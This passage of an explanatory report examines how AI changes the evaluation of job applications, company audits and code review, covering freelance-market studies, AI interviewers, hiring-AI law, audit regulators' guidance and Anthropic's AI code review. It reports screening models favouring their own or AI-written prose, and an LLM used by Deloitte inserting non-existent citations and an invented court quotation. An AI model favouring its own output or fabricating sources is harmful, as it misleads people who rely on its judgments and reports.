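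The new rule for written applications is about as hard to enforce as a rule that lets peer reviewers use AI to polish their reviews but not to generate them. A recruiter who sees only the final version can't tell whether the candidate wrote the first draft. Still, a merit of the rule is that candidates learn how the employer uses AI. Anthropic says it uses Claude to write job descriptions and interview questions, transcribe interviews and find people to approach, but doesn't let it make hiring decisions.

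### How a cover letter loses its value

Anthropic's original worry was reasonable. Economists call a cover letter a signal, meaning a visible sign of a quality the employer can't see. In Michael Spence's 1973 theory, a signal works because it is easier for strong candidates to produce than for weak ones.

Suppose that 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them would do it well. The strong candidates can each write a carefully tailored letter in one hour, because they already understand the work, while the weak candidates need four. If a better chance of an interview is worth two hours of effort to each candidate, only the 20 strong ones will write such a letter, and the employer can interview them and ignore the rest. This works even if the letters contain no useful information, because weak candidates don't think a good letter is worth four hours of effort.

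Suppose that 20 of 100 candidates are strong, and that a chatbot can write any of them a good letter in a minute. All 100 send one, so only 20% of the good letters come from strong candidates, and choosing by letter is no better than picking names at random. Strong candidates can't fix this by working harder on their letters, because the employer can't see how long a letter took. Once employers notice, they stop rewarding good letters and choose people on something else, such as price or past employers.

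Real letters were never this reliable, and some excellent workers write bad ones. The important question is how much employers were learning from them.

### Freelance applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025) give the most detailed answer in *Making Talk Cheap*. They studied Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 small coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

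An LLM, Llama 4 Maverick, scored how well each proposal fitted its job by answering nine questions about the proposal. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job, and counted double. The other four were about general qualities such as clear English. A proposal that was almost a copy of another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. Scores ran from 0 to 18.

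Galdin and Silbert also had data on how long workers took between opening the advert and applying. Before ChatGPT, the average was only about a minute and a half, but the same worker's proposals tended to score higher when they took longer. Workers hired with higher-scoring proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers evidently knew this, since they would pay more for workers with better proposals.

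| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer seriously considered | about 12 | about 17 |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help as much as a much better proposal | $26 | $15 |

"Much better" here means better by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores vary. The last two figures in the right-hand column come from jobs posted after March 2024, after employers had time to adjust.

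In April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, and workers who spent longer on them got lower scores. By 2024, a high score no longer predicted that the worker would do the job well, although this result is based on only 1,659 hires. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted success, but employers can't see it.

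Proposal scores varied more after ChatGPT's release than before. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer infer much about the worker from the difference.

The number of applications per job also more than doubled, but employers considered only about five more applications per job. As in the hypothetical grant example, evaluators' time did not grow with the number of submissions. Some of the increase in applications may have had other causes, such as more people looking for freelance work.

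### Who gains when the signal disappears

Galdin and Silbert couldn't tell from these figures whether employers hired worse people, so they built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market. Each worker in the model has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. More able workers find this effort easier, so they put in more, and their proposals are better on average. The employer then weighs the price, the proposal and the worker's visible record, and hires whoever seems the best value.

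In the model fitted to the earlier data, proposal scores had an estimated correlation of 0.55 with ability. Workers' visible characteristics, including their reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers had little else to judge ability by.

Galdin and Silbert then removed the proposals from the model. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5% because workers competed mainly on price. Price competition hurt high-ability workers most, since they tended to have higher costs and couldn't match the lowest bids.

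Employers hired less able workers but paid them less, and came out ahead by under 1%. Workers as a group lost 4% of their surplus, the amount by which their pay exceeds their costs. Good freelancers therefore have the strongest reason to want a reliable signal, but they can't create one alone. Employers could demand a better test but have little to gain from it.

The 19% figure comes from a simulation in which proposals are worthless. They had not quite become so by 2024, when a better proposal was still worth $15. The model also leaves out some benefits of LLMs, such as helping an excellent programmer with poor English explain their skills.

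A second study of Freelancer.com, *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), also found that AI made cover letters less informative, but found no evidence of an effect on overall matching rates or wages. The matching result is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's model, in which total hires fall by only 1.5% and the main change is in who gets hired, which an overall matching rate doesn't capture. The wage result is harder to reconcile with their model, which predicts a fall in wages. *Signaling in the Age of AI* adds that the harm could be greater in other job markets, where employers have fewer alternative signals and nothing limits how many jobs a person applies for.

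### An AI interviewer and a human decision

Applicants can't hand over an interview to a chatbot as easily as a cover letter, but interviews take up recruiters' time. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel tested whether an AI could conduct the interviews while people made the hiring decisions. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for 48 job postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

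The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. One group got a human interviewer, another got an AI voice agent called Anna, and the third could choose between them. The main results compare the 53,660 applications in the human and AI groups, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment. In every group, human recruiters judged the interview and a standardised test, then decided whom to hire.

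In a study summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there 30 days later. These are relative increases, so an offer rate of 10%, for example, would have risen to 11.2%. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

The last two figures count all applicants, which makes them more informative together than separately. If starts rose by 18% and the number still employed after a month rose by 17%, the share of new starters who stayed was almost unchanged:

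1.17 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 0.99

The AI seems to have helped recruiters recognise suitable candidates they would otherwise have rejected. If recruiters had just become more lenient, they would probably have hired more people who soon left. In their revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no fall in new hires' productivity.

Jabarian and Henkel attribute this result to the AI's consistency. Human interviewers differ in what they ask and how well they follow up, so a candidate's interview partly depends on who conducts it. The AI covered the same topics each time but still responded to what candidates said, and its interviews produced more information relevant to the hiring decision.

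Nearly four in five candidates who had a choice chose the AI interviewer over a human, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, perhaps because it was more convenient. However, candidates found it much less natural than a person, and technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, which offsets some of the time they saved by not conducting it.

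Jabarian and Henkel's study is better evidence that AI can improve an evaluator's decision than anything from peer review. It followed people into the job, whereas the ICML trial compared scores without knowing which papers were sound. But the AI gathered information for the decision, so the study doesn't show that an AI could have made it. The study also covers only one company hiring for one kind of work. If the number of jobs was limited, some of the extra offers may have come at the expense of candidates with human interviewers, and the gain would shrink if AI interviewed every candidate.

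AI interviews can also influence whom recruiters choose. In *Better Together* (2025), recruiters who saw reports from AI interviews picked candidates with weaker CV scores but stronger skills, as judged by the AI. But only about a quarter of those invited completed the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. An interview that long restores some of the effort applying used to take, and the people who want the job most may be the most likely to finish. It also favours people with time to spare. An employer that spends no staff time on each interview can demand one from thousands of candidates it will never hire.

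### Screening models that prefer AI prose

When employers use AI to read applications that candidates wrote with AI, the model may favour its own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested for this bias using 2,245 human-written CVs from before LLMs were common. Several models rewrote the opening summary of each CV, using the facts in the rest of it. Each model then compared two summaries of the same person, its own and another, and chose the one it judged stronger.

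The larger models chose their own summaries far more often than the human ones. After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing, such as length and tone, the gap between the two rates was 67 to 82 percentage points for the major models. A gap of 82 points means that a model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. The gap was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

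Much of this may be a preference for AI prose in general. When Xu and colleagues compared models with each other, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own writing, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for theirs. The test also exaggerates the effect in real applications, because the models had only the summaries and had to pick one. A recruiter's software would normally also have the candidate's education and work history.

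In November 2026, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues ran a more realistic test with newer models, reported in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, the most favoured writer gained 0.45 points on average and the least favoured lost 0.53. When they also saw the CV, the biggest average advantage shrank to 0.12 points. The strongest preference any model showed for its own writing was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially none. For comparison, well-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones on their CVs alone.

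Small differences can still matter near a cut-off. Even when everyone used the same model, about two of the 25 stronger candidates lost their places because the AI screening scores were noisy. In the worst case, all the stronger candidates used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, while the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About two more of the stronger candidates then lost their places because of the choice of model, roughly doubling the number.

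Pagan and colleagues worry that the bias hurts people who can't pay for a good model. This is probably a small group, since several leading chatbots have free versions. A bigger concern is people who don't use AI at all. Their study compared only AI-written letters, so it doesn't contradict the strong preference for AI over human prose that Xu and colleagues found. Neither study tested whether the newer models still prefer AI prose when they can see a full CV.

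The scoring models rewarded a close match to the job advert far more than any other feature of the letters. Galdin and Silbert found that similar tailoring had stopped predicting good work. An employer that has an LLM rank cover letters may therefore be giving weight to a signal that human employers have learned to discount.

Xu and colleagues cut a model's preference for AI over human writing by 17% to 63%, either by telling it to ignore who wrote the text or by having it vote alongside smaller models with weaker preferences. An employer could also leave the cover letter out of the automatic score, though candidates can use AI to polish their CVs too.

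### Laws that regulate only the employer's AI

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems used in employment and education as high-risk, so their makers and users must meet special requirements, including human oversight. As of December 2026, most of these duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). They now apply to hiring and education systems from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish technical standards on how to comply. Employers must already take steps to ensure that staff who use AI understand it.

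New York City's rule, Local Law 144, is narrower but already applies. Employers that rely heavily on automated tools to choose candidates must have an independent auditor check them for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = selection rate for the group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

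If a tool passes 30% of white candidates and 21% of Black candidates, the ratio for Black candidates is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a low one and keep using the tool, although the figure could help a candidate who sues for discrimination. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. Penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

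Ordinary discrimination law may matter more than either. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023, job seekers argue that Workday's screening software discriminated against Black people, women, disabled people and people over 40. Workday sells the software to employers but does no hiring for them, so the case tests whether a vendor can be liable for its customers' rejections. Claims Journal reports that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let most of the claims go ahead, including one that the software penalises signs of illness such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the claims and says its tools look only at qualifications.

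More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse class status for the other claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

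Workday argues there is no evidence its AI ever scored the great majority of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair point about individual stories, since most applicants for most jobs get rejected. Testing whether the software makes a difference would require comparing rejection rates by age with the feature on and off, and Workday says the data it handed over don't include ages. Candidates would struggle to prove anything, because they rarely know whether an AI assessed them.

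According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

### Why the law leaves candidates alone

None of these three measures restricts what candidates do with AI, mainly because employers have more power. The employer chooses the tool and sets the terms, and a candidate who objects can only apply elsewhere. Even that may not help, because more than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. A biased feature could reject the same person at hundreds of companies, whereas a biased recruiter affects the candidates of only one. A candidate who lies with the help of a chatbot normally deceives one employer at a time, and that employer can check references or dismiss the candidate later.

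Discrimination law gives employers duties that candidates don't have. A company that hires only young people may be breaking the law, but a candidate who applies only to companies with young managers is not. Rules on hiring software mostly extend employers' existing duties to a new way of choosing candidates.

Critics say the rules are expensive and came too early, and the EU partly accepted this when it passed the Omnibus to reduce the burden on business. Others argue that it is unfair to hold software to a higher standard than human recruiters, who also discriminate and usually face no annual audit. Strict rules for software could also push employers back towards human screening. Pagan and colleagues caution that their results don't show AI screening to be worse than human screening overall, and that some AI tools may reduce demographic bias.

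The rules can also miss bias against groups that aren't legally protected. People who write their own CVs are one such group, so a tool that marks them down could pass New York's audit. Pagan and colleagues suggest that regulators use the EU's high-risk rules to require tests for this kind of bias, which current guidance doesn't address.

A right to human review would help no matter what caused the mistake. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which rejected applicants thought more highly of the organisation when a human manager reviewed the AI's decision. As with reviews of exam marks, the review is useful only if the manager reads the application.

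### Testing people with or without AI

Employers can set their own rules for candidates, and the case for banning AI is strongest when they need to know what a person can do alone. A customer service agent, for example, has to understand a caller and answer immediately. Even in a job that uses AI heavily, someone has to notice when the model is wrong, and a candidate who can't do the basic work may not be able to.

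The argument for letting applicants use AI is that they will use it on the job. A programming test without AI may reward writing code from memory, which they will seldom need to do. It may also fail to show whether they can direct a model and check its work. Anthropic's position is awkward because it wants people who "excel at collaborating with AI" but normally tests them without it.

For written applications, a ban is likely to do more harm than good, because it mainly restrains honest people. On Freelancer.com before ChatGPT, a proposal two standard deviations above average scored about 11.1. The average proposal from the site's AI tool later scored 11.9. A candidate who obeyed a ban and wrote one of the best proposals on the site would therefore have looked slightly worse than a typical user of the tool. (An LLM gave these scores and may have favoured AI prose, though Galdin and Silbert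 found that its scores differed from people's no more than people's did from each other's.)

Employers would do better to let candidates write cover letters with AI and give the letters little weight. They can then test whatever the job requires people to do unaided in a short live exercise, where a ban on AI is easier to enforce, and set a separate task that allows AI for the rest. As with coursework, the second task has to be something the model can't complete well by itself. Both take evaluators longer than reading a letter, so employers would probably have to reserve them for a shortlist. Most AI screening happens when that shortlist is drawn up, which is also the stage candidates can see least.

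## Company accounts and their auditors

Auditors work under tighter control than any of the evaluators described so far, yet their main regulators let them use AI. A company prepares accounts showing what it earned, owns and owes. An independent audit firm then gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatements, meaning errors or frauds big enough to affect the decisions of investors and lenders. If the firm does this work badly, regulators can fine it and the client or investors may sue.

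Companies may use AI to keep their books and draft their accounts, though their directors remain responsible for them. Auditors may use AI too, but regulators require them to gather enough evidence, document their work and supervise it.

### What regulators ask of auditors who use AI

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) regulates auditors in the UK. Its *AI in audit* (2025) sets out what a firm should write down when it uses an AI tool. The firm should keep central records of how it developed and tested the tool, when auditors may use it and how to interpret its results. Each audit team should then record why the tool suited that audit and how it made sure the data were complete and accurate. The guidance adds no new requirements, since the FRC still assesses firms only against the existing standards.

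The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), published in March, covers LLMs and agents that carry out several steps with some autonomy. It includes two invented examples that differ in how much a person must check. In the first, an LLM summarises a company's board minutes, and the auditor still has to read the minutes. The summary saves little time but helps the auditor concentrate on the passages that matter. In the second, an LLM reads all of a company's sales contracts and software scores each one for the risk that the company recorded the revenue wrongly. Auditors test every contract above a certain score, but nobody reviews the scores one by one. Instead, the firm relies on having tested the tool beforehand on many kinds of contract.

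Ofqual wouldn't let an exam board mark scripts this way. The FRC can be more relaxed because the scores only direct auditors to the riskiest contracts, and other tests may cover the same revenue. The FRC also lets a firm accept a higher risk of faulty output if the whole audit is still less likely to miss a material misstatement than it would be with older methods. Few rules for peer reviewers include such a comparison. The firm and the partner who leads the audit keep full responsibility for its quality whatever the tool does, as the law firm RPC explains in *The risks and rewards of AI*.

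In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies. It has amended them to cover "technology-assisted analysis", meaning the analysis of electronic records with software. According to the PCAOB, the amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For companies that report by calendar year, the first audits under the amended standards will finish in early 2027.

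The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) contains the PCAOB's reasoning. Auditors who identify odd items during a test must find out whether these reveal misstatements or weak controls. If they test only selected items, they must also consider whether the rest could contain a material misstatement. The amendments don't deal specifically with AI, but the board listed AI as a possible future project in a 2026 consultation, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard setting priorities for the first time*.

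One aim of the amendments was to reassure auditors. In *Chair Williams Statement on Adoption of Amendments to Clarify Auditor Responsibilities*, Williams, the board's chair at the time, worried that some auditors avoided such analysis, even where it would have worked better, because they weren't sure the old standards allowed it. An unclear rule can therefore deter some auditors from using a method, as a ban would.

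Many other countries use standards written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In August 2026, the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three of them. The revisions would update the definition of audit evidence to cover digital records and strengthen the requirements to judge whether information is reliable. The board chose general principles over rules for particular technologies. Comments close on 15 December 2026, and the board aims to finish the standards in late 2027. In November, it published the first of four guides on managing AI tools. The others are due in 2027, and none will add requirements, according to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*.

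### Checking 60 entries or all 100,000

Auditors have traditionally tested samples because nobody could check every transaction. Suppose that a company's ledger has 100,000 entries worth £200 million in total, and that a manager has invented 20 sales of £50,000 each. If the company's profit is £10 million, the fakes account for a tenth of it. An auditor picks 60 entries at random and checks them against the underlying documents. The chance that the sample includes at least one fake is:

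1 − (99,980 ÷ 100,000)⁶⁰ ≈ 1.2%

The sample is still useful for detecting common mistakes. If 5% of all entries were wrong, the sample would include at least one wrong entry about 95% of the time, so finding none is good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. But nearly 5,000 entries could still be wrong, and a clean sample is almost no evidence against a fraud confined to 20 entries.

Auditors know this and often make an entry's chance of selection proportional to its value. The fakes make up 0.5% of the ledger by value, so the chance of catching at least one rises to 26%.

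Now suppose an AI tool scans the whole ledger and flags 90% of the fakes and 1% of the genuine entries. That gives 18 fakes and about 1,000 false alarms. Checking them all at 20 minutes each would take about 340 hours, compared with 20 for the sample. With a stricter threshold, the tool might flag 60% of the fakes and 0.1% of the genuine entries, leaving 112 entries to check, 12 of them fake. The table assumes the auditor recognises every fake they examine.

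| Method | Entries checked | Hours | Fakes found, on average | Chance of finding any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 60 | 20 | 0.01 | 1.2% |
| Sample weighted by value | 60 | 20 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Loose scan, then 60 flagged entries at random | 60 | 20 | 1.1 | 67% |
| Strict scan, all flagged entries | 112 | 37 | 12 | 100% |
| Loose scan, all flagged entries | 1,018 | 339 | 18 | 100% |

In the third row, the auditor spends the same 20 hours checking as with a random sample but is over 50 times as likely to find a fake. Finding one fake usually leads an auditor to look for more.

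It is less clear whether an auditor may work this way. When the PCAOB consulted on its amendments, several respondents asked whether auditors could sample the flagged items or had to check them all. According to the SEC notice, the board accepted that a scan might flag hundreds of items but declined to prescribe what to do with them. Auditors may sometimes deal with items as a group, for example if exchange-rate changes explain a whole set of differences between invoices and payments, but they may not be able to when the items are unrelated.

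An auditor who checked 60 flagged entries and ignored the other 958 would therefore find it hard to defend the audit if a fraud was discovered later. An auditor who had never run the scan would have no unexplained flags on file, despite having done a worse audit. The PCAOB doesn't require auditors to use such tools, so cautious firms have some reason to avoid them or to set a threshold that produces few flags.

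### What a full scan misses

Many of these tools look for unusual entries rather than wrong ones. The FRC's 2025 guidance illustrates this with an invented audit of a retailer. The tool flags a group of entries because their values are uncommon for entries with that description posted at that time. The auditors find that the values are correct, so they investigate why the entries looked unusual. They discover that the transactions are genuine, but that the company had given the wrong description to other entries, which the tool had passed as normal.

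Such a tool will classify a mistake as normal if the company makes it constantly. The firm in the example therefore combines the tool with fixed rules, such as flagging any entry posted to a combination of accounts that its experts consider odd. The firm then has to use both judgement and experiments with real data to decide how much weight to give each test and what combined score should trigger an investigation.

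A scan of every entry may also provide only shallow evidence about each one. For example, if the manager invented both the invoices and the shipping records, software that compares their quantities will find that all 20 fake sales match. The PCAOB notes that auditors may also need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as customers' orders and payments. A random sample is still worthwhile alongside a full scan, because auditors can examine 60 entries far more thoroughly than software can examine 100,000 from the ledger alone.

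### Forged documents and unexplained alarms

Auditors generally treat documents from outside the company as better evidence than the company's own records. But they often get those documents from the company itself, as electronic files that someone there could alter or replace. An image generator can now produce a convincing fake of a supplier's invoice in seconds, and an LLM can write the matching order and emails.

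The PCAOB's amended standards address this weakness. When a company passes on outside information in electronic form, the auditor must find out where it came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then either test whether the company changed the information and judge the effect of any changes, or test the company's controls over the information. These checks should help against a clerk who swaps files, but less against senior managers who control the whole system. Asking the bank or the customer directly is safer in that case.

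Trying to detect AI-made documents is less promising. An AI-made invoice isn't proof of fraud, because honest suppliers may use AI too. The auditor needs to know whether the sale happened, so the standards on asking outsiders for confirmation and on checking stock may become more important. The IAASB (2026) plans to finish revising them in early 2028.

Auditors may also rely on tools whose workings nobody fully understands. The FRC wants them to know which features of an entry led the tool to flag it, because a sale flagged for its size needs a different check from one flagged for the person who posted it. It doesn't require firms to explain how a neural network works internally. Techniques such as SHAP estimate how much each feature contributed to a flag, but these estimates describe how the tool's inputs relate to its outputs and may not reflect what happens inside it.

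Firms that buy an LLM from a vendor usually can't inspect its training data. The FRC still lets them use it, but suggests they may need to test its output more. This is reasonable, since auditors can measure how often a tool finds known errors without understanding how it finds them. But the results apply only to the kinds of company the firm tested the tool on, and a new version of the model may behave differently.

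### When the company and the auditor use the same model

An auditor can meet the usual tests of independence, such as owning no shares in the client, and still miss the client's errors because both use the same LLM. Suppose a company uses an LLM to read 5,000 sales contracts and decide when to record the revenue, and it gets 100 of them wrong. An auditor using another vendor's LLM might miss 20 of these errors. An auditor using the same model might miss 80, because the model may misread the same clauses in the same way. The two sets of results would then agree closely, making the accounts look more reliable than they are.

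These figures are invented, but the FRC uses the same reasoning when it suggests having one LLM review another's work within an audit tool. A different model may catch errors the first one missed. The FRC adds that even the same model can be a useful reviewer if its instructions set different priorities, so a shared vendor doesn't make the audit worthless.

Auditors can ask which model the client used, test their own tool on contracts that model is known to have misread, and have people read a random sample of the contracts on which both models agree. The last check is the most important, because otherwise nobody would look at those contracts.

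A shared tool also helps a dishonest company. A manager with access to the auditor's software could run fake sales through it and adjust them until it flagged none. This method doesn't work against a truly random sample, because nobody can predict which sales the auditor will check.

### Whether AI has made audits better

The best-known study predates LLMs. In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?* (2022), Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues used more than 310,000 employees' CVs from the 2010s to estimate how much the 36 largest audit firms had invested in AI staff. A one-standard-deviation increase in that investment was associated with a 5% relative fall (from 10% to 9.5%, for example) in the likelihood of a restatement, in which a company has to correct accounts it has already published. Firms that hired AI specialists may also have been improving in other ways, and restatements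 reflect only the errors that somebody eventually found.

Audit firms could produce better evidence themselves, but the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) found that none of the six largest British firms formally measured how its automated tools affected audit quality. Firms that monitored the tools mainly counted how many teams used the most popular ones, typically to manage software licences. The firms tested tools before releasing them, but a tool that works in a test can still make an audit worse if auditors trust it too much.

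The FRC published the review in June 2025 but collected most of the information in spring and summer 2024. At the time, the firms used generative AI mostly for chatbots and other office help and already planned to monitor their tools more closely, so the finding may no longer hold. Smaller firms are probably further behind, since the law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that much of the wider market is still weighing the costs and risks of AI before investing in it.

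Regulators' inspections are another measure of audit quality. The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they have at least 100 listed clients, and at least once every three years otherwise. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), inspectors found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they inspected at the four largest firms in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

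AI may not explain this improvement. In December 2025 the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, reported early signs of the fall and said in the same speech that AI had improved risk assessment, though he also warned about relying on it too much, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post offers another explanation, which it describes as speculation: the inspectors may have become more lenient. The Trump administration had replaced most of the board and cut its budget, and the PCAOB, unlike the year before, published no analysis of why the results had improved. Audit regulators worldwide reported a slight rise in 2025 in the share of inspected audits with at least one problem, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, which makes a technological breakthrough at the big firms a less likely explanation.

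Inspections are also too few to reveal a moderate benefit from one tool. If a tool cut the rate of deficient audits from 20% to 15%, researchers would need about 900 inspected audits with the tool and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. In 2025 the PCAOB inspected about 64 at each of the four largest firms. A cheaper test would be to plant errors in copies of old ledgers, much as AAAI's organisers did with papers, and compare how many errors auditors find with and without the tool.

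### Deloitte Australia's refund

In 2025 Deloitte Australia repaid part of its fee for a government report that contained AI-generated errors. The report reviewed the computer system that Australia uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Because this was consulting work and not an audit of accounts, the rules above on audit evidence didn't apply, and any checking beyond Deloitte's own was up to the client.

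The employment department paid about A$440,000 for the report and published it that summer. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o for part of the work, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment. The department said that the report's recommendations hadn't changed, which leaves it unclear what purpose the invented sources had served.

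Neither Deloitte's own review nor the client's caught errors that anyone could have found by looking up the references. Rudge could find them because the report was public. An audit firm's working papers are confidential, so outsiders can't check an audit in the same way. That is one reason audit needs official inspectors, and the same is true of most peer reviews, exam marks and hiring decisions.

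### What other evaluators could copy

Legal liability is the hardest part of this system to copy. Audit firms charge fees and can insure themselves, whereas a volunteer reviewer who risked a lawsuit over a bad review would stop reviewing. Conferences can impose a milder penalty by rejecting a careless reviewer's own papers, as ICML did. Exam boards, universities and employers can accept liability more easily because they have budgets and usually pay the people who mark or recruit for them.

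The rules on auditors' working papers are easier for other fields to copy. Under PCAOB standards, an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit must be able to understand from these papers what the team did, what evidence it found and what it concluded. Similarly, ICLR requires reviewers who use an LLM to submit their own original assessment and their exchanges with the model.

The time spent on record-keeping depends on who has to do it. ICML 2026 had about 87,000 reviews, so one extra hour of paperwork for each would have taken about 50 years of full-time work. A log that the reviewing site keeps automatically, as in the NeurIPS experiment, takes almost none of the reviewers' time. Even in audit, the FRC warns that excessive documentation can take time away from work that would improve quality more.

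Inspection could take surprisingly little time. If ICML had chosen 1% of its reviews at random and spent two hours on each, it would have needed about 1,740 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. An inspector could ask the reviewer to defend two criticisms from the review and check them against the paper. This would test whether the reviewer read and understood the paper, which a ban on AI is largely meant to protect, without requiring anyone to detect AI use.

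Inspection would deter individual reviewers less than it deters audit firms. A reviewer who writes five reviews would have only about a 5% chance of being inspected, while a large audit firm knows that inspectors will come every year and publish their findings. Inspection therefore suits organisations that judge people repeatedly, such as exam boards, research funders and large employers. A conference would need a higher inspection rate or a severe penalty to deter volunteer reviewers as much.

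Someone must also pay for the inspectors and keep them independent. Listed companies have to buy an audit, and they pay most of the fees that fund the PCAOB. Journals and conferences have no comparable source of money. They could ask experienced reviewers to inspect the work of others, but those reviewers already have the least time to spare.

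## Code written by AI and the people who review it

Most programmers and the people who review their code are allowed to use AI, as are companies and their auditors. In most software teams, nobody may add code to a shared program until someone else has approved it. The programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change that shows which lines to add, delete or alter. Automatic tests check that the program still works, while a reviewer reads the change, asks questions and may request corrections before accepting or rejecting it. In open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, the reviewers are maintainers, who are often volunteers.

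Reviewers look for bugs, especially vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. They also judge whether the change is worth having and whether other programmers will understand it later.

### More code than anyone can read

The gap between producing and judging is probably wider in software than in any other field, and Anthropic has published some of the most extreme figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main programs in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October ahead of its stock market listing, put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90% and the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level, Infobae reported.

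The Next Web gives a much lower figure for the second quarter, when the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output may have grown very quickly over the summer, or the two figures may measure different things. If "typical" means the median engineer, a few people running large teams of AI agents would raise the average without affecting the median. The amount of code also overstates how much useful work was done. In an internal poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated their output at only about four times as much.

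Whatever the right figure is, people can't review code 45 times faster. With 45 times as much code, an engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing colleagues' work in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to read the same share at the same speed.

### How Anthropic reviews its code

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that by March 2026, code output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year and review had become a bottleneck. In response, the company had a team of AI agents review nearly every pull request. The agents search for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, compared with less than $1 for each of AAAI's AI reviews.

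The share of pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic introduced the code review system. The system found issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

Anthropic sells this system, and the figures don't establish that fewer bugs reached users. An engineer who ignores a useless comment may not bother to mark it incorrect. One of the company's examples is more persuasive. The AI flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have stopped a service from verifying who its users were, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem.

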